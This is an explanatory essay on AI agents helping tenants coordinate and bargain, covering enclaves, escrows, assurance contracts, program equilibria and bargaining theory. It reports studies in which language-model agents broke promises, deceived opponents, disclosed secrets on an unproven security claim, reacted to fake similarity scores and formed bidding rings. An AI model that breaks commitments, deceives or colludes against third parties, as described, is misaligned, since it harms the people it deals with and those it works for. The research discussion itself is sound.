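Kenneth Arrow described a related problem in the sale of ideas. A buyer can't judge what an idea is worth without learning it, but once he has, he no longer needs to pay. Patents and non-disclosure agreements help somewhat, but the inventor has to discover the misuse and prove it in court. A tenant who wants to know whether her neighbours share a grievance has a similar problem, because she has to tell them about it to find out, and they can't forget it afterwards.

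In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in which the inventor's agent and the investor's agent meet inside an enclave, where the inventor's agent can explain the whole idea. If both agents accept a price, the program releases the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either agent walks away, the program deletes the session and the investor learns nothing. In their economic model, the inventor then does best by disclosing as much as the enclave can secure.

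The tenants could leave out the payment. If both agents concluded that their users would join, the enclave would reveal each tenant to the other. Otherwise it would delete both paragraphs. A neighbour loyal to the landlord could still learn the name of the tenant in apartment 12 by pretending to be interested. NDAI agreements handle this better for inventions, because the investor has to pay for what he learns.

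Stephenson and colleagues also calculate how valuable a secret can be before someone has a reason to break the hardware. They suggest splitting the secret among machines from several providers, so that a set number of providers would have to collude to reconstruct it. The secret is safe if each colluding provider's expected share of the gain is no larger than its expected penalty.

Suppose a list of the building's organisers is worth $180,000 to the landlord, one year of the rent increase. Each provider that breaks its own hardware has a 50% chance of leaving a trace, and if anyone is caught, every colluding provider pays $100,000. A single provider would expect to gain $90,000 and lose $50,000, so it might cheat. If the list is split so that three providers have to collude, they escape detection only 12.5% of the time. They also have to share the $180,000, so each expects to gain $7,500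 and lose $87,500. The amounts and the 50% are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Splitting protects a stored secret better than one in use, since a model that compares grievances has to read them in full on some machine.

### Whether agents recognise a safe place

An agent in a secure enclave is useful only if it will share information there. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this with ten language models in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. Each model played an inventor's agent that had to answer an investor's agent, and another model scored how much of the invention the answer revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The enclave and the attestation were fictional, but the models had no way to detect this.

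| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave, with no proof | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the attestation failed. But merely claiming security raised disclosure by almost half, so a landlord could exploit this by telling the tenants' agents that they are in an enclave. A passing attestation added hardly anything on average, though the models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64 when the attestation passed, while GPT-4o disclosed much less.

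The tenants can avoid much of this danger by having ordinary software, rather than a language model, check the signature and refuse to send anything if it is wrong. Excessive caution is harder to fix. Bottazzi and Park had earlier tested language models on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they had an NDAI-style private space, even though the space was meant to make secret pacts safer.

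### Waiting until enough others have spoken

A match between two tenants doesn't protect them much, because the landlord can refuse to renew two leases almost as easily as one. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) discusses a solution for people who are afraid to be the first to report something. A victim of harassment gives her complaint to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it sealed and forwards it only if someone else accuses the same person. She can also ask the intermediary to wait for more than one matching complaint.

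Each tenant's agent could deposit a statement with the escrow, such as "my user objects to the increase", along with how many other objectors the user requires before anyone sees it. Suppose ten tenants require at least 5 others, ten require at least 15, and five require at least 30. The escrow looks for the largest group in which everyone's condition is met. Here that group is the first 20 tenants, who each have 19 others. The last five don't qualify because even a group of all 25 would give them only 24 others each. The escrow therefore reveals the 20 to each other and keeps the other five statements sealed.

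Small changes can have large effects. If five of the tenants who wanted 15 others had not made a deposit, each of the remaining five would have had only 14 others, and the escrow would have released just the first ten statements.

Invented tenants are a danger here too, because five of them could release every statement whose owner asked for only five others, showing the landlord who the boldest tenants are. Escrows can also delay complaints, because a tenant who would otherwise have spoken up may deposit her statement and wait. If the threshold is too high, 30 people may wait for each other indefinitely.

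Somebody also has to hold the sealed statements. *Method for enabling privacy and trust in electronic communities*, a patent related to the work by Huberman and colleagues, warns that a break-in at a single third party that collects everything can bring down the whole system. An enclave could replace a human intermediary, and a model inside it could also match the complaint about the new rent with the worry about Mia's school. A tenant whose released statement objects to the increase still wouldn't have promised to do anything about it.

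### The agent's guess at what its user wants

These methods protect or compare what the agents put in, but none of them checks whether an agent has understood its user. The tenant with the job offer in another city has been looking at apartments for weeks, and an agent that reads his search history might conclude that he is angry about the rent. The enclave would then keep the agent's input confidential but compare a wish the tenant doesn't have.

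Suppose 30 of the 100 tenants would fight the increase, and each agent judges its user correctly 90% of the time. On average, the agents would enter 27 of the 30, plus 7 of the 70 who wouldn't fight. If every deposit required a group of at least 30, the escrow would open with 34 names, even though only 27 of those tenants would fight. The agents may also make the same mistakes, because agents that run on the same model are likely to misread the same kind of remark in the same way.

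Privacy makes such errors harder to find because nobody else can see the message from which an agent drew its conclusion. The errors are also hard to measure in advance. Bottazzi and Park first built a prototype app that compared two people's private profiles and revealed them only if the people were compatible. They wanted to use it to test how agents disclose information, but gave up because the profiles varied too much for them to reliably define the right answer.

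The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask its user before it enters anything. A question such as "Shall I tell the neighbours' agents that you object to the new rent, if at least 15 others do?" takes a few seconds to answer. But an agent that asked about every possible grievance would soon annoy its user, who might start to approve everything unread. A tenant who hadn't thought much about the increase may also start to object once her agent suggests it. An agent that asks only about the rent would miss some matches, but it would probably misrepresent its user less often than one that seeks allies for every complaint it finds in her mail.

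## How a group settles on a demand and gets enough people to commit

Suppose the agents have found 60 tenants who object to the rent increase. Some want no increase at all, some would pay $1,575 if the landlord repaired the lift, and some mainly want to avoid a long fight. To act as a bloc (a group whose agents bargain as one), the tenants need a single demand, and enough of them have to stand by it when doing so hurts them.

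### Drafting a compromise

The best-known system for drafting common positions is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in the journal *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election and shows the group the winner. The members criticise it, and the system drafts a revised version. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Unlike the tenants, though, they did not have to act on what they agreed.

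Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025), in *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, model how a larger group could build up a majority from small coalitions:

1. Every agent starts alone with an ideal text. There is also a status quo, which applies if nobody agrees on anything.
2. A program called the mediator picks two coalitions and proposes a compromise between their texts, giving the larger coalition more weight.
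3. Each member votes yes if the compromise is closer to its ideal than the status quo is. Those who vote yes form a new coalition, and the others stay where they are.
4. The process repeats until one coalition contains a majority.

For example, 20 tenants want to refuse any increase, while 10 who fear a long fight would offer the landlord $60 a month. The mediator proposes $20, which is nearer to the first group's position because that group is twice as large. Both groups prefer $20 to the landlord's $150, so all 30 tenants accept it.

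Sentences are harder to average than dollar amounts, so Briman and colleagues use a program that turns each text into 512 numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A language model writes ten sentences that combine the two coalitions' texts, and the mediator proposes the one whose numbers are closest to the weighted average.

They tested this on sentences about global warming, also written by a language model. With the best prompt, a majority formed after 4.8 steps on average. It took 7.5 steps when the model wrote only one candidate sentence, and 41.8 when it wrote a random one. These averages must come from small groups, because each step merges at most two coalitions. If 100 tenants started alone, they would need at least 49 steps to form a coalition of 50.

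Briman and colleagues also tried a rule that lets members leave a coalition only if enough of its other members approve. Under this rule, the final text was closer to what its supporters wanted. But when agents also rejected everything they liked less than the status quo, some runs failed to produce a majority within 10,000 steps.

The simulations involved no people, and the simulated agents never lied. Real agents would have a reason to lie. If the 10 cautious tenants claimed they would offer $120, the compromise would rise from $20 to $40, which is closer to the $60 they really want. Briman and colleagues leave such misreporting to future work. The mediator also has to know everyone's ideal text, so the tenants would probably want to run it in an enclave like the one in the previous section.

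Another weakness of the voting rule is that members compare each proposal only with the status quo, not with the text they already support. The 20 tenants who wanted no increase accept a $20 increase because the landlord is asking for $150. After several more mergers, they could support $100.

### Why people who agree may still not act

Even a demand that all 60 tenants like doesn't give any of them a reason to work for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued this in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If the tenants defeat the rent increase, each saves $1,800 a year whether or not she helped. If helping costs her $100 and the bloc would probably succeed without her, she does better by staying out. This is called *free riding*, and if everyone does it, the increase goes through.

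*Making Markets Work Better* (Tabarrok, 2017) quotes David Hume, who doubted in the eighteenth century that a thousand people could ever carry out a joint project, because each "would lay the whole burden on others". Hume's solution was government. Olson added that small groups often manage without government, since one member may gain enough to do the work alone. Large groups usually need compulsion or a benefit that only members receive, such as a trade union's insurance.

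Agents make organising easier, but they don't remove the temptation to stay out. They may even make it worse, because an agent that considers only its user's money won't take into account that she has to face her neighbours afterwards.

Other tenants would gladly join, but only if enough neighbours do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied such people in a 1978 paper on thresholds. Suppose one of the 100 tenants joins unconditionally, one joins when she sees that one other has joined, one when she sees two, and so on up to a tenant who waits for all 99 others. The unconditional tenant joins, the next follows, and eventually everyone has joined. If the tenant who waited for one neighbour waits for two instead, nobody follows the unconditional tenant. The bloc then has one member instead of 100, although the tenants' opinions are almost identical in both cases.

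Agents can solve this problem quite easily. The second building gets stuck because people join one at a time, after seeing who has already joined. If every agent submits its user's threshold in advance, as with the escrow for sealed statements, a program finds that all 100 tenants can join together, because each would then be joined by 99 others. But this doesn't help against free riders, who have less reason to join as more of their neighbours do.

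### Pledges that count only if enough others pledge

An *assurance contract* collects people's money only if the pledges reach a target. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way. Nobody pays if the pledges fall short, but a person who expects them to fall short gains nothing by pledging, so everyone may decide not to pledge.

The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). An entrepreneur organises the project and, if too few people pledge, pays a bonus to those who did. The word *dominant* comes from game theory, where it describes a choice that is best whatever the others do.

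Suppose ten tenants on the top floor want to bring a legal claim over a leaking roof. A repaired roof is worth $50 to each of them, and the claim costs $300. The organiser asks each for $30. If all ten pledge, the claim goes ahead and everyone gains $50 − $30 = $20. If anyone refuses, the organiser returns the money and gives each pledger $5.

A tenant doesn't know what the other nine will do. If all nine pledge, she gains $20 by pledging and nothing by refusing, because the claim fails without her. If any of them refuses, the claim fails whatever she does, but she gets $5 for having pledged. Pledging is better in both cases. All ten tenants can reason this way, so all ten pledge and the organiser never pays a bonus.

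Now suppose that the claim costs only $180, so that six pledges of $30 are enough. The repair still benefits all ten tenants.

| Pledges needed | Pledges from the other nine | Gain from pledging | Gain from not pledging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 0 to 8 | $5 | $0 |
| Ten | 9 | $20 | $0 |
| Six | 0 to 4 | $5 | $0 |
| Six | 5 | $20 | $0 |
| Six | 6 to 9 | $20 | $50 |

A tenant who expects six others to pledge can again free ride, keeping her $30 and still getting the repair. If seven tenants have pledged, each of them would rather withdraw, and if only five have, each of the others would rather join. The only stable number is six, because each pledger knows that the claim would fail without her, and everyone else gets the repair for free.

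The contract doesn't determine which six tenants pledge, and there are 210 possible combinations. If the tenants can't talk and all follow the same strategy, the only stable strategy is for each to pledge with a probability just under one half. The claim then goes ahead about 37% of the time. Agents that can talk could draw lots to choose the six. Those chosen have no reason to back out, and each tenant's expected gain before the draw is $32.

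Alternatively, the organiser could ask all ten for $18. Each tenant would again gain $32, and pledging would again be dominant. But every tenant would have a veto, and the landlord could stop the claim by paying one of them $40 to refuse. A lower target protects the group against a single refusal, but it lets some members benefit without contributing.

Somebody has to guarantee the bonuses, which can cost at most $45 here because no more than nine tenants can pledge without reaching the threshold. In the $300 case, a law firm could guarantee them at a profit by asking each tenant for $33 and keeping the $30 left over, and pledging would still be the dominant strategy.

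However, the firm would have to know what the repair is worth to each tenant. A tenant who values it at only $20 won't pledge $33 if he expects the others to pledge, and the firm then owes the other nine their bonuses. The blog post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts can't raise much money under most realistic conditions, mainly because it is hard to identify many people who value the good highly enough. It suggests that advanced AI might better predict how much people value a good. A personal agent may well know what a repair is worth to its user, but it has a reason to understate the figure if that might lower the user's share.

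In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says that he and two colleagues have tested refund bonuses in laboratory experiments "and they work!" He is assessing his own invention, though, and experimenters can tell participants exactly what the good is worth to them, which is harder to do outside a laboratory.

### Deposits and escrow

A pledge is of little use if a tenant can withdraw it when payment is due, and agents can't simply trust each other's promises. In the contribution game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Qwen model made 143 explicit promises, such as to put 15 tokens into the common pot, and broke 13.3% of them. The other models broke far fewer.

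In *escrow*, a neutral party holds money and releases it only under agreed conditions. Each top-floor tenant's agent could pay $30 into escrow, and the organiser would deposit the bonuses. If ten payments arrive by Friday, the neutral party pays the lawyer. Otherwise, it returns the tenants' money with the bonuses. This suits agents like dots, whose users have to approve every payment, because each user only has to approve the one deposit.

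The escrow holder could also be a program. The podcast episode *A Smarter Kickstarter (with Alex Tabarrok)* suggests running dominant assurance contracts as smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically, so that strangers don't have to trust each other as much.

This works for the legal claim because a program can count payments. A promise not to sign a new lease separately is harder to enforce, because no program can detect whether the tenant in apartment 40 has signed a paper lease. Somebody would have to report it, and both she and the landlord have a reason to keep quiet.

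The deposit also has to be large enough to stop a tenant from accepting a separate deal. Suppose the landlord offers the tenant in apartment 40 her old rent if she signs today, which would save her up to $1,800 a year. Losing a $100 deposit probably wouldn't stop her from signing. Losing an $1,800 deposit might, but the tenants who are behind on rent couldn't pay that much.

### Agents that read each other's programs

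Agents might be able to commit without deposits if each could see how the other will decide. Suppose the agents for apartments 12 and 40 must each hold out or sign without knowing the other's choice. If both hold out, each tenant saves $100 a month. If both sign, each saves $50. If only one signs, the landlord rewards that agent's tenant with a saving of $150, and the other tenant saves nothing.

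Signing is worth $50 more than holding out, whatever the neighbour does. So both sign and save $50 each, although they would have saved $100 each if both had held out. This is a one-shot *Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which holding out is cooperating and signing is defecting. "One-shot" means the players meet only once, so they can't punish each other later.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied what happens if players submit programs that can read each other's code before choosing. The tenant in apartment 12 could submit a program with the rule: "Hold out if the other program is identical to mine. Otherwise sign." If the tenant in apartment 40 submits the same program, both hold out. If she instead submits one that always signs, the programs no longer match, so both sign and she saves $50 instead of $100. Neither tenant can gain by changing her program alone, which makes the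 pair a *program equilibrium*. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea of committing to a conditional choice to Thomas Schelling's 1956 work on bargaining.

Identical code is a very strict requirement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant comment in one program is enough to make the other defect. If two tenants' agents came from different companies, they would almost certainly fail the test.

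A more tolerant program holds out if it can prove that the other program will hold out too. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will find the proofs if they can search long enough, even though each program's decision seems to depend on the other's. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, rederived this in a form that proof-checking software can verify. Nobody can exploit such a program, because it holds out only after proving that the other will too.

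A program can also simulate its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes one that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. The simulated program may also simulate the first one, but after about ten rounds on average, one of them cooperates immediately and all the others copy it. This simple version fails with 100 tenants, because each simulation would start about 89 new ones.

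Large groups also face the same choice as the ten tenants with the leaking roof. If all 100 programs hold out only when the other 99 are identical, one tenant's refusal to join ends the bloc. If they require only 60 identical programs among the others, one tenant can switch to signing without consequence, and so can the next, until 61 are left.

### What language models do in such games

Real agents could hardly prove theorems about each other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that a language model instead read the other agent's code and judge roughly what it will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this ability by showing models 239 programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was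 right 88% of the time when the programs had uninformative names, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled. Newer models would probably do better, but a tenant who relied on o4-mini at these error rates would have misjudged about one in every six to eight neighbours.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write such programs to play against each other over ten rounds, rewriting them after every round. Agents told to deceive tried more tricks but barely outperformed their opponents, and cooperative agents lost a little to them. The programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents mainly reacted to how the opponent had played. Because the same two agents kept meeting, they could also cooperate by ordinary tit for tat. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reading code makes cooperation possible in a single meeting.

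*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in single meetings, giving each a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and never at 100%. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players.

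Some models also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise. A landlord could exploit this by telling a tenant's agent that the other agent is 95% similar to it. The rule about identical programs is safer because each program checks the other's code directly.

Enforceable agreements worked better in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told six models to maximise their own points in four games with two or three players, and all the recent models consistently defected when they met only once. On a scale from 0 (everybody defects) to 1 (everybody cooperates), the average result was 0.07. When the models could agree on binding payments that depended on what each player did, the average rose to 0.80. An escrow could enforce such payments.

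Mediators scored 0.70. Here, a mediator is a third party with a public rule, such as "I'll cooperate for everyone if you all let me decide, and otherwise defect." The models proposed and voted on the rules themselves. Mediation is similar to program equilibrium but more practical, because the agents have to understand only the mediator's rule instead of each other's code. Letting players see one another's record with other partners helped much less, scoring 0.23 to 0.32. A bloc of tenants' agents would therefore probably do better with deposits or a shared mediator than with reputations, although none of these games came close to 100 players.

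### Why a prompt is weaker evidence than a program

*Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that programs can be transparent to one another in a way that people can't. A personal agent is less transparent than a ten-line program. It is a language model with a *prompt*, written instructions such as "Hold out until the end of the month if at least 60 neighbours do." Apartment 40's agent could show this prompt to apartment 12's, but its own behaviour also depends on its training, its memory, the provider's instructions and the user's later messages. Two agents with the same prompt may act differently, and the same agent may act differently on two occasions.

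The tenant can also send her agent a private message after the neighbour has read its prompt: "Sign if he offers $1,550." Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without the other noticing, reading the programs doesn't change which outcomes can be stable. In the tenants' dilemma, both would sign. The theorem is about programs, but its condition seems to fit prompts well. Testing the agent beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because it may behave differently when it gets an offer that wasn't in the test.

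Remote attestation could show which model and prompt an enclave is running, and rule out private messages. It still wouldn't show how the model will respond to a clever argument from the landlord. The tenants could therefore hand the decision from the model to a short, ordinary program. The program would hold the key that the agent needs to sign a lease electronically, and withhold it until the end of the month as long as 60 neighbours' programs do the same. The neighbours' agents could read the program's code and use attestation to check that it is running.

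Even this program would bind only the agent. The tenant could still sign the lease herself, risking only her deposit and her neighbours' opinion of her.

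## How bargaining as a group changes the price

A bloc with one demand and 60 committed members still needs the landlord to agree. The deal it can expect depends largely on the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. A party's *reservation price* is the worst price it would accept rather than let the talks fail.

### The rent for one tenant and for sixty

Suppose another building has 100 apartments in a more expensive part of town, where similar apartments rent for $2,000 a month. Moving would cost a tenant $2,400 in money and trouble, or $200 a month over a year's lease, so she would pay up to $2,200 a month to stay. If she left, the landlord would lose one month's rent before somebody else took the apartment at $2,000. That is about $167 a month over a year, so he would accept as little as $1,833 a month from her.

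Any rent between $1,833 and $2,200 leaves both better off than if she moved. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal with the highest product of the two parties' gains, a rule now called the *Nash bargaining solution*. At $2,100, the tenant gains $100 and the landlord $267, which gives a product of about 26,700. At $2,017, each gains $183, and the product reaches its maximum of about 33,600. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, including that the parties shouldn't pass up a deal both would prefer and that parties in identical positions should gain equally. If both sides care only about money and don't mind risk, the rule splits the surplus in half, so the rent is the midpoint of the two reservation prices.

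Now suppose 60 tenants would leave together. The landlord can't find 60 new tenants in a month, so each apartment would stand empty for three months. Averaged over a year, that would cost him $500 a month per apartment, so he would accept a rent of $1,500 to avoid it. But 60 households moving at once would compete for the same removal vans and vacant apartments, which could double each household's moving costs.

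| | Tenant pays at most | Landlord accepts at least | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenant | $2,200 | $1,833 | $2,017 |
| Sixty tenants | $2,200 | $1,500 | $1,850 |
| Sixty tenants, moving costs doubled | $2,400 | $1,500 | $1,950 |

At $1,850, each member saves $2,000 a year compared with bargaining alone, or $120,000 for the bloc. The doubled moving costs cancel more than half of that saving. In each row, the rent equals the market rent plus half the difference between the tenant's moving cost and the landlord's loss from an empty apartment. A bloc therefore lowers the rent only if acting together raises the landlord's cost of failing to agree by more than it raises the tenants'.

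The $1,850 rent also assumes that the 60 tenants would really move if the talks failed. But each tenant would still rather sign at $2,017 than move, and a landlord who expects this has little reason to offer less. The bloc therefore needs deposits or some other binding commitment.

### When size gives a buyer no advantage

If the landlord has a long waiting list, he can fill 60 apartments as quickly as one. His loss per apartment is still $167 a month, so the bloc pays $2,017 per apartment, the same as each tenant would have paid alone. The bloc offers 60 times as much business as one tenant, but it would also lose 60 times as much if no deal were reached. Size helps a group of buyers only when the seller would lose more per buyer by losing them all at once than by losing them separately.

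Members of a group can even pay more than they would if they bargained separately. Suppose ten households want boreholes for their heat pumps. The drilling company spends $10,000 to bring its rig to the village and $5,000 to drill each borehole, which is worth $9,000 to its household. Suppose also that each deal settles at the midpoint between the company's cost and the buyer's value. A household that bargains alone, knowing the other nine will buy anyway, can treat the rig as paid for, so it pays $7,000. If all ten bargain as one, their deal has to cover the rig too. The total cost is then $60,000 and the total value is $90,000, so they pay $75,000, or $7,500 each.

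If no household can count on the others, the rig may never come, and a borehole for $7,500 is better than none. Sellers also often have a different reason for giving group discounts, since one large order saves them money on advertising and delivery.

### Testing Krier's bargaining club

So far both sides have known each other's reservation prices, but real parties keep them private and have good reasons to misstate them. Krier tries to solve this for homeowners negotiating with a developer. Each owner privately enters the minimum they would accept, software turns the minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every owner receives the same price. Krier argues that owners then do best by being honest, because overstating can make the deal fail and "padding your number doesn't boost your check".

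The essay doesn't give a formula for the common price. If every owner has to find the price acceptable, it can't be lower than the highest of their individual minimums. Suppose Ana would accept $40,000, Ben $50,000 and Carla $90,000, and the project is worth $300,000 to the developer. The price is $90,000 each, or $270,000 in total, and the developer agrees.

Krier is right about Ana and Ben. If Ana entered $80,000, nothing would change. But Carla's number sets the price. If she enters $100,000, the developer can still just afford the $300,000 total, and she gains $10,000.

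Carla probably wouldn't know the developer's limit. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from $240,000 to $390,000. If she enters her true minimum, the deal has an 80% chance of going through, but she gains nothing from it. Her best choice for herself is to enter $110,000. She then gains $20,000 if the deal goes through, but the chance of a sale falls to 40% for Ana and Ben as well.

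The common price also blocks good deals when everyone is honest. A developer with a limit of $200,000 could pay all three owners their minimums, which total $180,000, but the club would demand $270,000.

Another rule does make honesty the best choice for the owners. It pays each owner the highest minimum they could have entered without preventing the deal. With a limit of $300,000, Ana would get $300,000 − $50,000 − $90,000 = $160,000. Ben would get $170,000 and Carla $210,000. Nobody can raise their own payment by lying, because it depends only on the limit and the other owners' minimums. But the payments add up to $540,000, so somebody outside the deal would have to contribute at least $240,000.

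### Why no procedure solves this completely

The need for outside money is not peculiar to this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one buyer and one seller who don't know how much the other values an object. They proved that, in general, no procedure can meet four conditions at once:

1. Both parties take part voluntarily.
2. Each does best by being honest.
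3. Nobody outside subsidises the deal.
4. The sale happens whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The theorem applies when the parties aren't sure that a worthwhile deal exists. If everyone knows that a tenant would pay at least $2,000 and that the landlord would accept less, they can agree on $2,000 and lose nothing.

The size of the loss implied by the theorem depends on the case, and for one buyer and one seller it can be tolerable. Suppose the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum for a used sofa are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $400. Even under the best possible procedure, they trade only when the buyer's maximum is at least $100 above the seller's minimum. About 44% of the worthwhile sales fall through, but those are the least valuable ones, so the procedure still captures 84% of the possible gains.

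If something outside the negotiation sets the price, such as a published rent index, neither side can change it by lying, and the sale goes ahead whenever both accept it. But *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that truthful bilateral trade is impossible even at a fixed price when the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods.

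Large groups do much worse when every member has a veto. Mailath and Postlewaite proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (1990) that if each member's value is private and independent of the others', the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project falls towards zero as the group grows.

Suppose a factory's new emissions would harm each of a town's 10,000 residents by either $50 or $100, with equal probability, and earn the factory $90 per resident. The average harm is $75, so a deal in which the factory pays residents to accept the emissions is almost certainly worthwhile. But a resident with $50 of harm can claim $100 with little risk of stopping the deal, since theirs is one claim among 10,000. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the factory would have to pay everyone about $100, which is more than it earns.

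This is a serious problem for Krier's example, because his developer needs a price that every homeowner accepts. The tenants are in a better position, since a bloc of 60 can bargain without the other 40. The residents could let a majority decide for everyone, but then some would receive too little to cover the harm done to them.

Faster negotiation doesn't get around these theorems, but agents could help more by proving some of the facts behind their users' claims. For example, a secure enclave could check the landlord's vacancy records without revealing them to the tenants. But no document shows how much a family values staying near the children's school, and users could choose agents that exaggerate. Bargaining over many things together may also help, because a tenant who has to rank ten requests can't claim that each matters most.

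### A fee on inflated claims

Krier recognises that some owners will still name absurd prices and proposes an "option fee". Owners would periodically pay a percentage of the price they claim, so a high claim would be expensive to maintain.

Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a developer willing to pay either $90,000 or $100,000 per owner turns up. By claiming the higher price, Carla gains $1,000 a year on average. A 2% fee on the extra $10,000 costs her only $200 a year, so she still exaggerates. A 10% fee removes the advantage, but then an honest claim costs her $9,000 a year, even if no developer ever comes. At 15%, she would do better to claim less than her true minimum. The right rate depends on the chance of a sale, which differs from street to street and which nobody knows exactly.

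The fee also falls on anyone with a high minimum, so a family with an asthmatic child would pay as much as a neighbour who is bluffing. Krier also proposes reducing the voting weight of people who repeatedly overbid, and making any coalition that blocks a project compensate those who lose from the veto. But people due compensation would have an incentive to exaggerate their losses.

### Side deals and the division of the gains

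The landlord can also break the bloc by buying off one member. Suppose the bloc collapses if even one of its 60 members leaves. He could give one tenant a year without rent, which would cost him about $24,000, and still make far more than if the bloc had held, if the others then signed at $2,017.

Having spare members gives the bloc only limited protection. If it needs only 50 members, the landlord has to win over 11 tenants. He can offer them a rent slightly below the $1,850 that the bloc would have won, so he earns almost as much from them as he would under a deal with the bloc. The remaining 49 then each pay $167 a month more than they would have under that deal, which brings him about $98,000 a year. If the tenants already expect the bloc to fail, he can win them over with a smaller discount. The bloc could demand a clause that extends any better offer to all its members, which would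 make side deals much more expensive.

Members may also leave because they can do better in a smaller group. A division of the gains is in the *core* if no subgroup could get more for its members on its own. If each tenant saves more in a larger bloc, equal savings are in the core, because the members of any group that left would save less.

A bloc is much less stable if a sale doesn't require all of its members. Suppose the developer needs only two of the three owners' plots and will pay $300,000 above their minimums. If the owners share this equally, Ana and Ben can drop Carla and take $150,000 each. Carla can then offer Ana $160,000 and keep $140,000 for herself, which leaves Ben with nothing. Whatever the three agree on, two of them can earn more without the third, so the core is empty.

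Suppose instead that the developer needs Ana's plot and either of the other two. Ana can play Ben and Carla off against each other until she gets the whole $300,000, which is the only division in the core. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives a less extreme division. Each member gets the average, over all the orders in which the members could join, of what they add to the group's total by joining. Ana completes the deal, and so adds the full $300,000, in four of the six orders, and Ben and Carla do so in one each. Ana therefore gets $200,000 and each of the others $50,000. This division may seem fairer, but it is outside the core, because Ana and Ben would get $250,000 between them and could make $300,000 without Carla.

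For a bloc of 60, the number of possible orderings of its members has 82 digits, so software would have to average over a random sample. It would also need to estimate what every subgroup in the sample could have won, and the members' agents would probably argue about those estimates.

A fair division can also reward an owner for lying about their minimum. When all three owners had a veto, the developer's $300,000 exceeded their combined minimums by $120,000. If he pays it all, the Shapley value gives each owner $40,000 above their minimum, so Carla gets $130,000. But if she claims a minimum of $120,000 instead of $90,000, the apparent gain shrinks to $90,000, or $30,000 per owner, and she gets $150,000.

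### Rings among bidders

Personal agents will often compete for the same thing, such as a used car. In a *bidding ring*, the bidders agree not to bid against each other. Suppose three users would pay up to $10,000, $9,000 and $7,000 for a car that its owner won't sell for less than $5,000. In an open auction with rising bids, the price stops at about $9,000. If the three agents hold a private auction first and only the winner bids in public, the car sells for $5,000. If the winner splits the $4,000 saving equally with the other two, each of the three gains about $1,333 at the seller's expense.

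A ring is easier to maintain in an open auction than in a sealed-bid one. In an open auction, the chosen bidder can respond to a cheat by bidding up to $10,000, so the others gain nothing by cheating. With sealed bids, the chosen bidder has to bid close to $5,000 to save money, and another member could secretly bid $5,100 and take the car. The paving contractors who fix their tenders have this problem, which is why they check the results afterwards.

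A ring of agents would also attract people who only want a share of the saving. Someone with no interest in the car could register two invented bidders. The ring would then split the $4,000 five ways, and he would collect two $800 shares. The user who would really pay $9,000 also has a reason to bid $9,900 in the private auction, because that makes the saving look larger.

### When both sides refuse to give way

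Landlords can form blocs too, and their agents can also make binding commitments. In the expensive building, a deal between the landlord and the bloc of 60 is worth $700 a month per apartment, the difference between $1,500 and $2,200. If the landlord's agent learns in time that the tenants' agents have bound themselves to pay no more than $1,780, it does best to accept that price. So each side has a reason to commit first.

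*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation mainly concerned with catastrophic conflicts between powerful AI systems. In the example, two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of something they both want, before either can verify what the other has done. In the building, 60% of the surplus is $420, so the tenants would insist on paying at most $1,780 and the landlord on receiving at least $1,920. The tenants would then have to move out, and the two sides would together lose $504,000 over the year.

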